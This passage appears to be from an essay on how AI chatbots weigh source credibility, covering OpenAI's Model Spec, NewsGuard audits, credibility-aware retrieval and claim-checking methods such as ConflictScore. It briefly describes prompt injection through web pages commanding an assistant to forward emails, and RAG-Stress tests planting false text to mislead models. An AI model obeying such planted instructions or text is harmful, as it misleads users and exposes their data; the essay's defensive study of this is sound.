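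OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more detailed. It tells the assistant to answer factual questions using evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where views differ, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should also express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. In one example, the assistant looks up Paraguay's population instead of relying on memory, then gives the date and explains that the website it used drew on United Nations data.

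"Acceptance" is the weak point in this rule, because publicity can create it. In September 2025, the trade press accepted the 80% figure far more widely than the view that nobody had measured the share. Evidential support would have favoured the second view, and the *Spec* doesn't explain what to do when the two criteria conflict.

When OpenAI writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all", it is referring to instructions hidden in web pages, such as a command to forward the user's emails. An assistant could ignore every such command and still repeat the page's statistics. Anthropic's constitution also distinguishes information from commands.

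The *Spec* also lets businesses change many defaults. In one example, a shop tells its customer-service assistant not to bring up competitors' products, and the assistant complies. A security vendor could presumably give its support bot a similar instruction. However, OpenAI says that where people expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT, outside customisation must not introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions.

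### Stated rules and measured results

Both documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the *Spec* is a document "outlining intended model behavior" and report that an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The update could help with questions that contain such a premise, like "Why does AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?", but this would need to be tested.

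The tests so far are not very encouraging. NewsGuard audited election answers after both companies had published these rules, and ChatGPT still cited the partisan lookalike sites more often than any other chatbot. Novaknown puts Claude's rate at 50%. The chatbots almost never gave warnings. They may not have known who owned the sites, in which case they followed the rules as well as they could and still misled people. GPT-5's low score for source discernment in Learn2Discern is not encouraging either.

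Putting better rules in the prompt may not achieve much. *ConflictScore* tested three models by having them write reports from documents that contradicted each other. With no advice about conflicts, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. With detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements, the share was 50.2%. For the open model Qwen3-32B, it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring partly explains this, because it can penalise a report that attributes each side's claim in its own sentence. Even so, a company that writes "be sceptical of unreliable websites" into a document should probably not assume that its model will do so.

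### Rating sources before reading them

The strictest method keeps weak sources away from the model. The rating company NewsGuard has launched a chatbot that uses only sources its journalists rate as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 they have rated. The advantage is that a page the model never sees can't influence it. A warning may not be enough, since small models kept following a hint even when told in the prompt that it was untrustworthy.

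A list of approved news sites would work better for questions about yesterday's news than for questions about AI security, for the same reasons that approved venues are a poor filter for training data. If a vendor coined a term last week, the list might exclude every source that mentions it, though "no reliable source has covered this" would be a good answer.

Developers could also have the model itself rate each site, which takes little effort and covers more of the web. But models often have too little information about less popular sites to rate them, and smaller models tend to make up a rating anyway.

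### Labels beside the answer

An external label can tell the user more about an answer's sources without changing the answer. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displays a score of 15 out of 100 with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month and includes ratings for more than 13,000 sites.

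A user who sees that warning can ask for another source, but by then the chatbot has already written its answer, and TASS's version may be in the first sentence. The people who pay for such a tool would probably have checked anyway. Novaknown points out that the labels are an add-on and aren't built into the chatbots.

The score also applies to the whole site, so paid articles on a well-rated trade site would share its rating. For AI security, the label "a vendor paid for this article" would be more useful than any numerical score.

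### Credibility-aware retrieval

A system can weight pages by credibility, which is less drastic than filtering them out. It might multiply each page's relevance by a credibility score when selecting pages. It might also give the model the source's name along with the text and leave the weighting to the model.

ASTUTE RAG, a system covered in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), keeps retrieved passages separate from what the model recalls from training. It groups claims that agree, then keeps track of each claim's source while resolving conflicts. Huang notes that this addresses the problem of repeated claims that share an origin, since several retrieved pages may derive from one article, and several of a model's own drafts may repeat one memorised error.

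Keeping the source labels made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points on one set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 0.7 on another, and rose by 0.6 overall. A label can help only if the sources conflict and the model has learned something useful about the source.

Instructions about which source should prevail seem to matter more. *RAG-Stress* (2026) took questions that a model could answer correctly without help and gave it a text with one assertion changed to support a wrong answer. Across fifteen systems, switching between two policies on source priority changed how often the systems followed the false text by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the question set. Although an answer's position is not evidence of its truth, the false answer misled the systems most, on average, at the end of the text and least in the middle.

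Preferring memory isn't a general solution either. It protects a correct answer from a planted page, but it would also stop a model trained in 2025 from learning about the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026.

### Checking each claim

The most laborious method, *ConflictScore*, splits an answer into single claims and compares each one with every retrieved document, regardless of the site's reputation. It records whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Some older checks pass a claim if any document supports it, so a single planted page would be enough. *ConflictScore* detects when other documents disagree, and the model can then revise its answer.

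Researchers tried this on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, giving each model the top ten Google results for every question. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose with each addition:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search results only | 82.60% |
| Search results and advice to weigh the evidence | 83.87% |
| Feedback on conflicts and a chance to revise | 85.03% |
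| The same, after rating how trustworthy the documents were | 85.19% |

The last step, rating the documents, raised accuracy by 0.16 points, or one or two of the test's roughly 800 questions, which is too little to show that it helped. The conflict feedback raised accuracy by 2.4 points over search results alone. On the questions where it found a conflict, the model corrected 25 of its 39 wrong answers and changed 7 of its 182 right answers to wrong ones.

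One of the published failures is a small example of the four-article problem. A model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then switched to the wrong answer because four documents that looked authoritative said that chewing it was illegal too. *ConflictScore* treats all documents equally and doesn't check whether they share an origin. Adding the tracing step would clearly improve it, probably more than asking the model how much it trusts each page.

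Checking also takes time and money. The basic comparisons took nearly ten seconds per question in one run, and a long answer with twenty sources would need many more comparisons. A chatbot could check only the claims that matter, such as a statistic a user is about to put in a board presentation.

### Objections to rating sources

Critics argue, with some justification, that source ratings contain hidden political judgements. Models' own ratings have treated reliable right-leaning outlets more harshly than others, and human raters also have to make judgement calls. NewsGuard has lowered the New York Times's score for not separating opinion from fact clearly enough, and it reversed its verdict on MailOnline after the paper objected. Published criteria and a way to appeal make such mistakes easier to fix, but they don't make the ratings neutral.

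A model that refuses to rate sources still favors some of them, probably those that publish more, as with unlabelled training data. In the election audit, left-leaning lookalike sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often.

A system can avoid much of this argument by reporting who owns a source instead of scoring it. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, found that American Independent Media was behind one new Alaskan site and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another. Naming both owners would treat the two sites alike and let readers judge them. The rule would have to apply to every source with a known backer, including videos sponsored by AI companies and safety groups.

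Ratings also favour big outlets, since rating companies reach those first and nobody will rate most personal blogs. Much of the harm from this bias comes from treating unrated sources as unreliable. An unknown author has no track record to raise or lower the likelihood ratio, so a model has to estimate it from the page itself. A page that links to its data and explains how to repeat the count may deserve a high ratio.

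The strongest objection seems to be that ratings ignore a source's expertise on particular claims. Better ratings of whole sites can't fix this, because the likelihood ratio depends on both the source and the claim. A security company may deserve a ratio of 20 when it reports a flaw that it found and others can reproduce, 1.5 when it publishes a survey about worried managers, and 1 when it predicts loss of control. A site score has to average these into one number. Site scores still help exclude known hoax sites, where the ratio is low for nearly every claim. To weigh a vendor's claim about AI risk, the model has to read what the vendor did.

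Judging a source by its method also has a weakness, because a model can now write a convincing methods section in seconds. The approach works only when some of the method can be checked against something outside the source, such as a dataset, a vulnerability record or a person who could deny having taken part.

### What an answer about a vendor's statistic should tell the user

When a chatbot repeats a vendor's number, it should tell the user which study the number came from, rather than which news site covered it. It should also say who paid for the study and whether the funder sells a remedy for the problem studied, or say that it couldn't find out.

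A model can usually describe how a figure was produced in one clause, such as "managers answered a survey" or "investigators examined the machines". The date it gives should be when the researchers collected the data, because an article from this week may repeat a figure from two years ago, and AI-assisted attacks have changed a lot in that time.

If informed people dispute a number, the answer should name them and give their reason, but it shouldn't invent a debate to look balanced. Critics can have interests too, so a rival vendor's objection needs the same scrutiny as the original claim.

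All of this takes only a few sentences. Asked how much AI is helping ransomware gangs, a chatbot that found the Proofpoint survey could answer:

In a 2026 survey by Proofpoint, which sells ransomware protection, 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. That figure reflects victims' impressions, and victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email. Proofpoint's own strategy chief said AI hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks of all kinds since September, but gave no percentage. This search found no count of AI-assisted ransomware attacks based on investigations of individual cases.
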